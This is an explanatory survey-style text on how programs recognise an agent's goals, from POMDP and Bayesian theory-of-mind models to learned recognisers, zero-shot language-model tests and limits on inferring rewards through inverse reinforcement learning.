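Recognition took much longer than planning. But the simulations do not depend on what the recogniser has observed, so it could store and reuse them.

Three or four actions were often enough to identify the goal in the drawers and kitchen problems. However, the test behaviour favoured the method, because Ramírez and Geffner generated it from the same values the recogniser used, with an actor that always took the action that looked best. Results were good with at least 1,000 simulations and a high β. A high β would be expected to suit such a consistent actor, so these results do not show which β would suit a person.

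### What the recogniser has to be given

The actor and the recogniser share the entire POMDP except for the goal. The recogniser returns only a probability for each goal, so someone has to supply the initial belief, the sensor model, the transition probabilities, the costs and β. If a friend has told the man that B is in drawer 1, and the initial belief given to the recogniser doesn't reflect this, his search for B will look like a search for A.

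Ramírez and Geffner propose four extensions. The recogniser could consider several possible initial beliefs, each with its own prior. It could treat not seeing an action as evidence if it would certainly have seen that action. It could use any of the actor's own observations that it sees, and it could allow for its sensors confusing one action with another. None of these extensions estimates the sensor model, the costs or β. Ramírez and Geffner leave the general case, in which the actor's model differs from the recogniser's, to future work.

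The first extension of goal recognition is to infer the agent's beliefs together with its goals. Suppose a housemate has swapped the contents of Alice's cupboards, so that the oranges are now on the left and the beans on the right. The robot saw the swap but doesn't know whether Alice did. She is equally likely to want coffee or juice, and equally likely to know or not know about the swap. Going to the wrong cupboard adds one action, and β is 1, so 73% of the time she makes the choice that looks better to her.

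| What Alice wants and knows | After she opens the left cupboard | After she sees the oranges and opens the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, unaware of the swap | 37% | 53% |
| Coffee, aware of it | 13% | 20% |
| Juice, unaware of it | 13% | 7% |
| Juice, aware of it | 37% | 20% |

If the robot assumed that Alice shared its knowledge, it would give juice a probability of 73% after her first action. Allowing for both beliefs reduces this to 50%, because she may have gone left for the oranges that are there or for the beans that used to be there. Her second action distinguishes the two explanations, because by then she knows where everything is, and if she wanted juice she would probably have taken the oranges.

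### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Cognitive scientists study how people make this kind of inference about one another. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a student, Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may want a book and wrongly believe the library is open. He may be almost certain it is closed but need the book so badly that the walk is worth it. If he is carrying a book due the next day, he may know the library is closed and be on his way to the night drop box.

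Their model represents the actor's decision as a POMDP and puts a prior on both his initial belief, b₀, and his rewards, R:

P(b₀,R|O) ∝ P(O|b₀,R) × P(b₀,R)

To calculate the likelihood of a path, the model computes what the agent could see from each point, updates the agent's belief to reflect this, and multiplies the probabilities of the agent's choices. A strong desire and a doubtful belief can therefore explain the path about as well as a weaker desire and a more confident belief.

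Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested the model with animations of a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit his campus, which has only two parking spots for them. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck there, although it never appeared on the screen. A recogniser that considers only the trucks he can reach would miss both the preference and the expectation.

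The scenarios differed in building layout, the student's starting point, his path and whether there was a truck in the far spot. Sixteen participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before setting off. The analysis covers 73 scenarios and leaves out five in which his path made no sense under any combination of belief and desire.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three alternatives. In one, the student knows where every truck is, and in another, he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third leaves out his beliefs and desires and predicts participants' ratings from the direction he moves in, using weights fitted to those ratings. The table shows the correlation between each model's output and participants' average ratings.

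| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also made its judgements of desire worse, because the student's trip around the building is hard to explain if he already knew that the Lebanese truck was in the far spot.

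The last model predicted belief ratings almost as well as the full one. Baker and colleagues point out that the last model's predictions fell mostly into two clusters and varied little within each, but the overall correlation alone gives little reason to prefer the full model. A better reason is that the full model predicts both kinds of rating with the same assumptions.

The correlation of 0.91 for desires mainly reflects differences between seven types of scenario, such as those in which the student goes straight to the near truck or checks the far spot and comes back. Ratings of desire hardly changed within a type, and the model did not predict the small differences there. Ratings of belief depended more on details such as how far the student had to walk to see the far spot, and the model predicted some of this variation.

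*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012), which appears to describe the same experiment, suggests that beliefs are harder to infer because no movement shows what a person believes is in a glass as directly as reaching for the glass shows that she wants it. The analysis covers 54 of the trials and includes a model in which the student has an initial belief but never updates it. This model's correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. To interpret why the student turned back, a recogniser has to represent both what he expected to find behind the building and what he learned there.

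As with the dots in mazes, these correlations measure agreement with observers, since there was no real student whose beliefs anyone could check. Baker and colleagues also specified the rest of the actor model, in which the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his belief by Bayes' rule and loses a small fixed amount of utility with each step. They chose β to fit the ratings.

A recogniser often has no such description of what the actor can perceive. Persiani and Hellström's *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind* gives the example of a computer system that runs a building and has a record of which doors are locked. If someone walks towards a locked door without fetching the key, the system should infer that she thinks it is open. The method searches for combinations of beliefs, goals and action models that would make the observed actions part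 of an efficient plan. It doesn't need information about what she can see, but it has to assume that she is acting efficiently. If she knows the door is locked and has forgotten the key, the method will tend to attribute a false belief to her.

### Two uses of a POMDP

In all the POMDPs so far, the uncertain agent is the actor. Researchers also use POMDPs for a recogniser that has to decide where to look or how to help. The two uses are easy to confuse because both involve a hidden state and a belief.

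| | POMDP as a model of Alice | POMDP as the robot's own problem |
|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | Where the beans are | Where Alice is and what she wants |
| Whose belief it is | Alice's | The robot's |
| What the rewards describe | Her drink and her effort | Recognising her goal, helping her, and the cost of looking |
| What the solution is for | Predicting what Alice will do | Choosing what the robot should do |

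Amato and Baisero (2019) named the second kind of problem in *Active Goal Recognition*. In one of their examples, a robot has to clean a bathroom and fetch some food, and also be at the right door when a person wants to leave. The state of its POMDP combines the robot's situation, the person's situation and the person's goal. The robot can work on its own tasks, observe the person or commit to a prediction of her goal, and each action may have a cost. Their general definition allows the person to be uncertain too, but in the version they work out she knows her surroundings perfectly, so an ordinary planning model is enough to describe her. The problem is a POMDP only because the robot cannot always see her and never sees her goal.

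### Recognisers that choose where to look

Suppose an actor is heading for one of two places, and a recogniser can put a single motion sensor anywhere on the map. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, by Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, uses this example to show that the busiest spot may be a bad choice. If the best routes to both places pass through it, a signal there reveals nothing about the goal. A sensor on only one of the routes is useful even if it isn't triggered. If 90% of people going to the first place would trigger it, and 5% of those going to the second, the lack of a signal raises the probability of the second place from 50% to 90%.

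The recogniser keeps a probability for every combination of the actor's position and goal. At each step it predicts where an actor with each goal would move next, then updates the probabilities using what it observes, even if the actor isn't in view. It chooses its own movements to increase its reward, which is the sum of the squared goal probabilities. With two goals, the reward is 0.5 when they are equally likely and rises to 0.82 when one has a probability of 90%. The reward doesn't depend on which goal is correct, since the recogniser can't observe the actor's goal.

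Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulated grids with three candidate goals and an observer that could see only a few squares ahead. They counted a run as successful if the true goal had a probability above 50% at the end. In the larger grid, a planner that simulated possible futures succeeded in 86% of runs when the observer started three squares from the actor, but in only 30% when it started ten squares away. A simple rule of moving towards the actor's most likely position succeeded in 80% of runs from three squares away and 60% from ten. The planner looked an average of four steps ahead in the larger grid, which was often too few to reach a sighting.

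The treatment of empty views helped more consistently. Given the same observations, the recogniser did better in every setting than a passive method that learned only from sightings. The actor took the best path according to a private map of costs. The recogniser could identify the goal without this map because it treated departures from its own estimate of the best path as random choices. The method assumes that the actor is unaware of the observer, so it doesn't cover an actor who hides or signals.

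In *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning*, Saborío and Hertzberg (2024) judge a robot by how well it helps. In one of their simulations, a worker checks a machine and may need a screwdriver, a multimeter or a spare part. The robot earns 5 points for bringing a tool the worker needs and loses 10 for bringing one he doesn't. It loses 2 if a tool he needs is missing and 0.5 each time it looks at what he is doing.

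With these scores, whether looking first is worthwhile depends on how likely the worker is to need the screwdriver. If the probability is 50% and anything that happens later is ignored, bringing it has an expected score of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5, and leaving it has an expected score of −1. Looking first has an expected score of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2, provided one look would settle the question in time. At a probability of 95%, looking first and bringing the screwdriver straight away both have an expected score of 4.25. Above 95%, bringing it straight away is better because the penalty for looking is larger than the expected loss it would prevent.

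Saborío and Hertzberg compared a standard POMDP planner with one that gives extra credit, while planning, to steps that meet the worker's needs. With a moderately skilled worker, the standard planner scored −23.4 on average and the other scored −7.9. Both planners completed every run, so the difference comes from the number of wasted trips, delays and looks. The score doesn't measure recognition separately from help. The worker always needs the multimeter, for instance, so the robot can earn points for bringing it without working out which part of the machine is faulty.

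Saborío and Hertzberg gave the robot a simulator of the worker, along with the worker's goals and level of skill. The robot plans with this simulator, so it can anticipate only the kinds of work that someone has already specified.

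## Recognisers learned from behaviour

All the recognisers in the last three sections need somebody to describe the actor's world, whether as a map, a list of actions or a POMDP. A learned recogniser gets its information from recorded behaviour or from practice in a simulator. Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues report in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* that methods that learn from recorded sequences of actions usually need a lot of them, and assume that whoever produced them acted optimally or at least rationally. They add that methods that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, need a simulator that can be run as often as needed.

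The oldest learned recognisers are classifiers, which assign each observation a label from a fixed list. Mirsky and colleagues mention one for an American football video game that identified the opposing team's play fast enough to be useful during the game. They doubt that it could handle new plays, and later methods differ mainly in how much of this problem they solve.

### One Q-function per goal

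Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate Q-function for each candidate goal before observing the actor. Their program, GRAQL, starts each Q-function as a table with a zero for every pair of state and action. It then acts in a simulator, and after each step it moves the entry for that state and action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This applies the Bellman equation to one experience at a time, so the program doesn't need the transition probabilities. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9.

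The simplest way to recognise a goal from these tables is to add up the Q-values of the observed actions under each goal and choose the goal with the highest total. For example, Alice is in the office corridor, with the kitchen three cells to her right, the printer three cells to her left and a reward of −1 per step. She takes two steps to the right.

| Alice's action | Q-value if she wants the kitchen | Q-value if she wants the printer |
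|---|---|---|
| First step right | −3 | −5 |
| Second step right | −2 | −6 |
| Sum | −5 | −11 |

The kitchen wins by 6. If this gap were the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable one goal is than the other, the kitchen would have a probability of 99.8%. But under the Boltzmann choice rule with β at 1 and equal priors, the log-odds are only 4, which gives 98%. The rule requires the probabilities of the actions in each state to add up to 1, so the logarithm of an action's probability is

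log P(a|s,G) = Q_G(s,a) − log Σ exp(Q_G(s,b)), summed over all the actions b available in s

The sum of Q-values leaves out the second term. For Alice's first step this makes no difference, because she is equally far from both goals and the term is the same for each. By her second step she is nearer the kitchen, and her best action has a Q-value of −2 for the kitchen and −4 for the printer. The sum counts this difference of 2 as further evidence, although it comes from her first step, which the recogniser has already counted.

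This can change which goal comes first. Suppose we first see Alice one cell from the kitchen, and she steps away from it towards the printer. That step has a Q-value of −3 for the kitchen and −5 for the printer, so the kitchen has the higher sum, while the Boltzmann rule gives the printer a probability of 88%. With GRAQL's own rewards, the kitchen also wrongly comes first, with a sum of 81 to the printer's 66.

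Amado and colleagues also propose two measures that first turn the Q-values into a policy by dividing each Q-value by the total for that state. They call this a softmax, but that name normally refers to the Boltzmann rule, which has an exponential and a β. If Alice wants the kitchen, GRAQL's rewards give her first step Q-values of 81 for going right and 66 for going left, so the policy gives going right a probability of only 55%. One measure, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares this policy with one that always takes the observed actions. The other finds the first observed action to which the policy gives a probability of 10% or less, and ranks highest the goal for which this happens latest.

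They tested GRAQL on ten problems in each of three domains. Each problem had four candidate goals, deliberately chosen to be hard to tell apart, and a planner generated the behaviour. Their accuracy figures use the generous measure that also counts correct rejections of wrong goals, so the table shows two of their other measures instead, averaged over five tests in which the recogniser was given between 10% and 100% of the actions. The first figure in each cell is how often the answer included the true goal, and the second is the share of returned goals that were correct.

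| Domain | Sum of Q-values | Policy comparison | Ramírez and Geffner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 98%, 96% | 94%, 94% | 92%, 56% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 100%, 83% | 90%, 90% | 100%, 40% |
| Grid | 70%, 70% | 88%, 88% | 98%, 62% |

Ramírez and Geffner's method seldom missed the true goal, but it often returned several goals tied for first place. The sum did worst in the grid, where its accuracy by the more generous measure was still 85%. Its preference for nearby goals may explain the lower accuracy there, since the grid is the domain most like the corridor, though the experiment did not test this. Wasteful moves affected the policy comparison more than the sum. With half the actions observed in the blocks domain, the policy comparison found the goal in all ten problems when the actor was efficient, but in only five when the actor made a detour. The sum found the goal in ten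 problems with the efficient actor and nine with the detour.

GRAQL needs another Q-function if Alice might also want the photocopier. If somebody locks a door in the corridor, it has to relearn all its Q-functions, because every Q-value depends on the old layout. *ODGR* (2024), a paper on recognising goals that change while the recogniser is in use, points out that this approach learns a policy for each goal in a set fixed in advance.

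The experiment also relied on hand-written models. Amado and colleagues generated their simulators automatically from the same kind of planning files that Ramírez and Geffner's method uses. GRAQL never reads those files, but somebody had to write them before it could train.

### Learning from solved examples

*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) presents GRNet, a neural network trained on pairs of action sequences and goals. The network reads the names of the observed actions in order. For every fact that could be part of a goal, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that fact is to be part of this actor's goal. GRNet then adds up the numbers for the facts in each candidate goal and chooses the goal with the highest total.

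In one of their examples, an actor picks up block C, stacks it on B and picks up F. The network outputs 1.000 for "C on B" and 0.017 for "F on C", so the goal of achieving both facts scores their sum, 1.017. The other candidate, "G on H" and "H on F", scores 0.003. Since no output is negative, adding a fact to a goal can never lower its score. If Alice's candidate goals were "coffee" and "coffee and a bagel", the second would always score at least as high as the first.

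Because the network scores facts instead of whole goals, it can choose from a list of goals that it has never seen. It needs new training only if the goals or observations include facts or actions that were missing from its examples. However, its only input is the names of actions. If Alice takes the long way round because a door is locked, the input cannot include that fact, so her sensible detour may look like evidence of a different goal.

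Chiari and colleagues trained their recogniser, GRNet, as a separate network for each of six planning domains, using 55,000 examples per domain. A planner generated the examples, and a second planner produced half of the test behaviour. The test problems were new and had between six and 21 candidate goals. Given 30% of the actions, GRNet chose the right goal in 53% to 77% of problems, depending on the domain, compared with 39% to 69% for the landmark recogniser of Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi. Given 70% of the actions, GRNet's range was 83% to 96% and the landmark recogniser's was 76% to 90%. GRNet was ahead in every domain, even though the landmark recogniser was counted as correct whenever the true goal was among those it returned. GRNet took 0.06 seconds per problem on average, and the landmark recogniser took 1.2 seconds.

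GRNet's results were very similar for plans from either planner, which is some evidence that it had not just learned patterns specific to one planner. But nobody tested it on people, and at one a day, collecting 55,000 examples of Alice's mornings would take 150 years. In one domain, training on a fifth of the examples reduced accuracy to below 40%, even when the network was given 70% of the actions.

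### Comparing behaviour with past records

Process mining is a set of techniques for turning an organisation's logs of what people did into diagrams of how work gets done. *Goal Recognition Using Off-The-Shelf Process Mining Techniques* (Polyvyanyy, Su and colleagues, 2020) applies these techniques to logs sorted by goal. For each goal, the recogniser builds a Petri net, a diagram of which actions can follow which, including choices and repetitions. The net generalises a little beyond the log. For example, if somebody once walked in a circle on the way to the bakery, the net may allow any number of circles.

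To recognise a goal, the program finds the path through each net that best matches the new behaviour, and adds up the mismatches. It gives later mismatches more weight, and increases the total further if the most recent actions do not fit. In one example, the first three of five moves match a net and the last two don't. Each mismatch counts as 1 and is multiplied by its position in the sequence, which gives 4 + 5 = 9. The program then doubles this once for each of the two unmatched moves at the end, which gives 36.

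The probability of a goal is proportional to exp(−β × mismatch), but β here is calculated from the observations:

β = 1 / (1 + the smallest mismatch for any goal)

If Alice's walk has a mismatch of 0 with the bakery net and 2 with the station net, β is 1 and the bakery has a probability of 88%. If the mismatches are 4 and 6, β is 0.2 and the probability is only 60%. The recogniser becomes less confident when behaviour fits none of the nets well. Polyvyanyy and colleagues interpret this as allowing for irrational actors, and also as a measure of trust in the learned nets. The formula can't distinguish an irrational actor from an unreliable net. On the day Mill Lane closes, everybody's sensible new route will have a large mismatch and look as irrational as aimless wandering.

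Unlike GRAQL and GRNet, this method has been used with records of what people did. The experiments included two logs of permit applications and one of daily activities, for which no planning model existed. *Fast and accurate data-driven goal recognition using process mining techniques*, a later journal paper, reports accuracy comparable to that of methods that need more knowledge of the environment, on both synthetic and real data.

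Adding a goal requires records of people pursuing it, but the existing nets can stay as they are. A change in the environment is harder to handle, because the recogniser can learn people's new behaviour only after they have adapted. *Adaptive goal recognition using process mining techniques* proposes three strategies for updating a recogniser of this kind over a series of recognition tasks.

### One policy for many goals

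A goal-conditioned policy takes both the state and the goal as inputs, so a single network can replace GRAQL's separate tables. The recogniser uses the network to calculate how probable each observed action would be if the actor had a particular goal. Meta-learning, which has a similar purpose, trains a program on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one with little further training. In both cases, the designer still has to choose the range of training tasks.

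*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) extends the idea to several actors. Two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings might be surveying the area together or pursuing separate goals, so the recogniser has to infer who is working together and what each team's goal is. The paper's network takes a candidate team and a candidate goal as inputs. For each hypothesis, the recogniser adds up the log-probabilities of the observed actions under the learned policy. Unlike with GRAQL's sums of Q-values, the difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds under that policy, apart from the effects of a lower limit on the probabilities and a penalty for goals that turn out not to have been reached.

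The difficulty is the number of hypotheses. In the test, four agents form two teams of two, and each team stacks blocks in its own workspace. There are six ways to assign the agents to the workspaces and 1,092 possible goals for each team, giving 6 × 1,092 × 1,092, or about 7.2 million, hypotheses. A team's score does not depend on the other team's goal, so the recogniser can score each team separately. For each assignment of agents, the sum of the two teams' best scores is an upper limit on the score of any hypothesis. If that limit is below the tenth-best score found so far, the recogniser can skip every hypothesis with that assignment without losing any of the top ten.

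At the last step, this method constructed ten complete hypotheses, while an exhaustive search constructed all 7.2 million. The total running time fell by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9. Both searches gave the same first choice at every step, and by the end that choice was correct in every run.

The perfect score comes from only five runs at each of four levels of random error, and the separate workspaces made it easy to tell who was working together. The recogniser identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average. In the runs without errors, it took 6.4 steps to identify both the teams and their goals. Those runs lasted only 7.0 steps on average, so there would have been little time left to help or interfere.

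The same network covers any goal in its library, so a new stack of two to four of the seven blocks needs no further training. An eighth block or a fifth agent would not fit its inputs, so either would require a new network.

### Language models without special training

A large language model learns from text, some of which describes how people do things. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tests whether this training is enough for a model to recognise goals without examples or further training. The prompt contained the hand-written planning model, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The language model had to give every goal a probability, list those tied for first place and then explain its answer.

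The test used four models: GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's most advanced at the time, the older GPT-4o, the smaller open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. The four domains were block stacking, a campus, package delivery and dock-working robots. The table compares the results with those of a landmark method. The first figure is how often the returned goals included the true one. The second is the average precision, where a recogniser scores a half if it returns the true goal with one other, a third if it returns it with two others, and so on.

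| Actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45%, 39% | 67%, 28% | 47%, 15% | 44%, 16% | 3%, 3% |
| 50% | 69%, 64% | 77%, 54% | 45%, 32% | 36%, 23% | 7%, 6% |
| 100% | 99%, 89% | 97%, 94% | 79%, 66% | 45%, 32% | 25%, 24% |

With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS included the true goal much more often than the landmark method did, but it returned an average of 4.9 goals, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. The landmark method had higher precision until the models could see the complete plan. Returning many goals also explains GPT-4o's perfect record on the campus problems when it saw few actions. Each problem had two candidate goals, and with 10% of the actions GPT-4o returned an average of 1.9 of them.

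The paper goes a little too far in concluding from GPT-4o's flat hit rate that it relied on prior knowledge and failed to use the additional evidence. Its hit rate was 45% with all of the actions, about the same as with 10% of them, and between 32% and 38% with 30% to 70%. But it returned 4.1 goals on average with 10% of the actions and only 1.8 with all of them, from lists of about 14. Choosing that many at random would include the true goal about 28% of the time in the first case and 13% in the second. GPT-4o must therefore have got something from the complete plan, though far less than GPT-OSS did.

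Plan length also affected accuracy. The dock-working robots needed about 52 actions, and GPT-5.4 found their goal in only 54% of problems when it could see every action. GPT-OSS and the landmark method both reached 93%. Qwen often returned no answer, so its scores only partly measure how well it recognises goals.

Some of the errors may come from the prompt, which did not say that actions could be missing. GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same probability when a sequence seemed impossible. The prompt also asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so the explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers. The paper suggests reversing the order in future tests.

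A language model needs no retraining when the goals or the environment change, because the user can describe the change in the prompt. In this test, though, the prompt contained a complete planning model, which learned recognisers were meant to make unnecessary.

### Whose rewards?

GRAQL's Q-functions describe a simulated agent trained on rewards that a designer chose. Alice plays no part in the training, and the designer's choices can affect the answer. Suppose the designer sets a reward of 200 for the kitchen and 100 for the printer, and Alice takes two steps towards the printer. The Q-values add up to 249 for the kitchen and 171 for the printer, so the recogniser picks the kitchen. If both rewards were 100, it would pick the printer from the same two steps.

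Amado and colleagues write in their conclusion that Q-learning learns the preferences of the agents under observation, but these preferences were an input. Zeng and colleagues had earlier estimated an actor's rewards from her behaviour before trying to recognise her goal. Discussing that work, Amado and colleagues call the reasons for an actor's choices redundant for goal recognition. Their results support this for the task of naming one of four goals, where GRAQL did well with the same arbitrary reward for every goal and after only 500 practice runs per goal.

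The Petri nets are learned from the behaviour of the actor, or of people like her. They would show that Alice usually avoids the steps on her way to the station, but not how much she dislikes them. GRNet has no reward function either. It could correctly report "coffee" every morning without estimating how much Alice values coffee or how often she expects the grinder to jam.

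## Why a recognised goal is not a model of the agent

With each kind of recogniser described so far, a person supplies part of the description of the actor and the program infers the rest. The table compares the usual version of each method.

| Method | What somebody supplies | What the recogniser infers | What it does not estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan library | The plans, their steps and usually their probabilities | A goal, a partly completed plan, sometimes the next action | Rewards, beliefs, discounting, choice noise |
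| Planner | An action model, costs, candidate goals, often β | A goal, sometimes a plan | The actor's own costs, what the goal is worth to her, β |
| Inverse planning | An MDP for each goal, β | A goal, sometimes a subgoal or partial plan | Her beliefs about how actions work, discounting, β |
| POMDP | An initial belief, a sensor model, transition probabilities, costs, β | A goal | Costs, discounting, β, how she perceives the world |
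| Learning | Records sorted by goal, or a simulator with rewards | A goal | Her rewards, beliefs and discounting |

Some of the work already described goes beyond recognising goals. Pynadath and Wellman inferred a driver's preferred speed, and Baker and colleagues inferred both which food trucks a student liked and what he believed about them. They could do this because their models included those quantities as unknowns.

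In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) define a model more broadly, as any function that takes some of the observed history and predicts a property of the agent. By that definition, a goal recogniser is a model of the agent, and the goal is the property it predicts. Albrecht and Stone say that plan recognition can predict the goal and, to some extent, future actions. They treat utility reconstruction, which estimates what the agent is trying to maximise, as a different method, and note that generalising from an agent's past actions can be difficult without knowing its preferences. Carmel and Markovitch, for example, modelled opponents in games such as checkers by how many moves ahead they search and how they value positions.

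Albrecht and Stone also list the assumptions a method may make about the agent. Its choices may be deterministic or random, and its behaviour fixed or changing. If there are several agents, they may act independently or together, and their goals may agree or conflict. The modeller may or may not know which factors the agent takes into account. If Alice goes to a different café when it rains and the recogniser has no record of the weather, her choices will look random. Albrecht and Stone also include assumptions about how much of the environment each party can observe. But two people can satisfy all the same assumptions and still make the same choice for different reasons.

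### Two reasons to walk further

Alice has time to visit one café before work. The near café is two steps from her door, and the far café is six steps away in the opposite direction. She goes to the far one. Her discount factor is 0.9 per step. She may be fussy, valuing the far café's coffee at 20 and the near one's at 10. Or she may be doubtful, valuing both at 10 but thinking the near café has only a 0.3 chance of being open.

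| | Value of going to the near café | Value of going to the far café |
|---|---|---|
| Fussy Alice | 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 | 20 × 0.9⁶ = 10.6 |
| Doubtful Alice | 0.3 × 10 × 0.9² = 2.4 | 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.3 |

A recogniser that reports "the far café" is right about both Alices. Suppose each then sees a sign saying that the near café is open. Fussy Alice had already assumed that it was, so she still walks to the far one. Doubtful Alice now values the near café at 8.1 and goes there instead.

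Under either explanation, a range of numbers is consistent with the visit. Fussy Alice prefers the far café whenever 20γ⁶ is greater than 10γ², which holds for any discount factor γ above 0.84. If γ is 0.9, the far café could be worth anything above 15.3 to her, and Doubtful Alice could put the chance that the near café is open at anything below 66%.

Observing more mornings of the same kind helps very little. With β at 1, fussy Alice goes to the far café 93% of the time and doubtful Alice 95% of the time, so one visit there raises a recogniser's probability that Alice is doubtful from 50% to 51%. If doubtful Alice's β is 0.88 instead, the two have the same choice probabilities, and a year of such mornings would not distinguish them unless an occasional visit to the near café changed doubtful Alice's mind about its opening hours. One morning with the sign up would distinguish them. If Alice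 then went to the near café, the probability that she had been doubtful would rise from 50% to 93%.

Economists meet this problem when they predict the effects of a new law. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish models that summarise behaviour from models that infer the preferences behind it. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied too little for past behaviour to show what a much lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated people's preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They found that a lower car tax combined with a higher petrol tax could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Knowing only that somebody's goal was to own a car would not have produced these predictions. Their accuracy depends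 on the estimated preferences, since the government had not tried the change.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The sign would let a recogniser tell fussy Alice from doubtful Alice, but some other differences can't be detected from her choices at all. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, an action's probability depends on β × Q. If we multiply every reward by k, every Q-value is multiplied by k too, and dividing β by k cancels the change. An Alice who values the cafés at 20 and 10 and has a β of 1 therefore has the same choice probabilities as one who values them at 200 and 100 and has a β of 0.1. Her choices don't show whether she cares a great deal and chooses carelessly or cares less and chooses carefully. A recogniser can compare two people's β only if it assumes that their rewards are measured on the same scale.

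Even calling β carelessness is an interpretation. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that the actor always makes the best choice but has reasons the observer can't see, such as a friend waiting at the near café that morning. Machine learning researchers often derive it by assuming that the actor likes to vary her choices for its own sake.

Rewards are also ambiguous when β is known. In 2000 Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning, showed that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with anything Alice does. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β, uneven choices rule out a constant reward, because equal Q-values would send her to each café half the time. How often she walks to the other café also shows how close the two options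 are in value.

Another ambiguity survives the Boltzmann rule. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 as potential-based shaping. Choose any number Υ(s), called a potential, for each state. Whenever the actor moves from s to s′, add γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to her reward. Along any path, what she gains by entering a state she loses again, after discounting, by leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains:

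New Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Υ(s)

All the Q-values in a state shift by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same, and so do her choices.

Suppose we make such a change in Alice's kitchen, where her grinder works nine times in ten, γ is 0.9, and each action takes 1 unit of effort. We give the state with ground beans a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. Grinding then gains an average of 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05, and any action that uses up or abandons the ground beans loses 5.

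| | Alice who wants coffee | Alice who enjoys grinding |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for trying the grinder | −1 | 3.05 |
| Reward for brewing | 9 | 4 |
| Reward for pressing an orange, beans whole | 6 | 6 |
| Reward for pressing an orange, beans ground | 6 | 1 |
| Q-value of grinding, grinder works nine times in ten | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Q-value of grinding, grinder works half the time | 5.75 | 8.82 |

In the current kitchen both Alices grind beans equally often, though the first puts up with grinding for the coffee and the second enjoys it. With a worse grinder, the first Alice usually presses an orange, which is worth 6, while the second usually keeps grinding. They differ because the second Alice enjoys grinding whether or not it works. If she enjoyed it only when it produced ground beans, the two would behave alike with any grinder, as long as their discount factor stayed the same.

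### What an observer could learn from perfect data

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom is left. Their observer knows the actor's complete policy, the transition probabilities, γ and β, and lacks only the rewards. The actor follows the Boltzmann rule, with Q-values that allow for her own future randomness. For any choice of a value v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy:

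R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s. The observer can choose the values freely, because her behaviour gives no direct information about them.

Counting the unknowns also shows that the policy does not determine the rewards. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only three independent numbers per state, or 300 in all. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

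Recent work confirms and extends this limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that richer data from the same environment do not remove the ambiguity. But if the reward depends only on the state, the observer can recover it up to an added constant, provided the transition probabilities meet a certain condition. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. It adds that rewards for things the actor never does are also undetermined.

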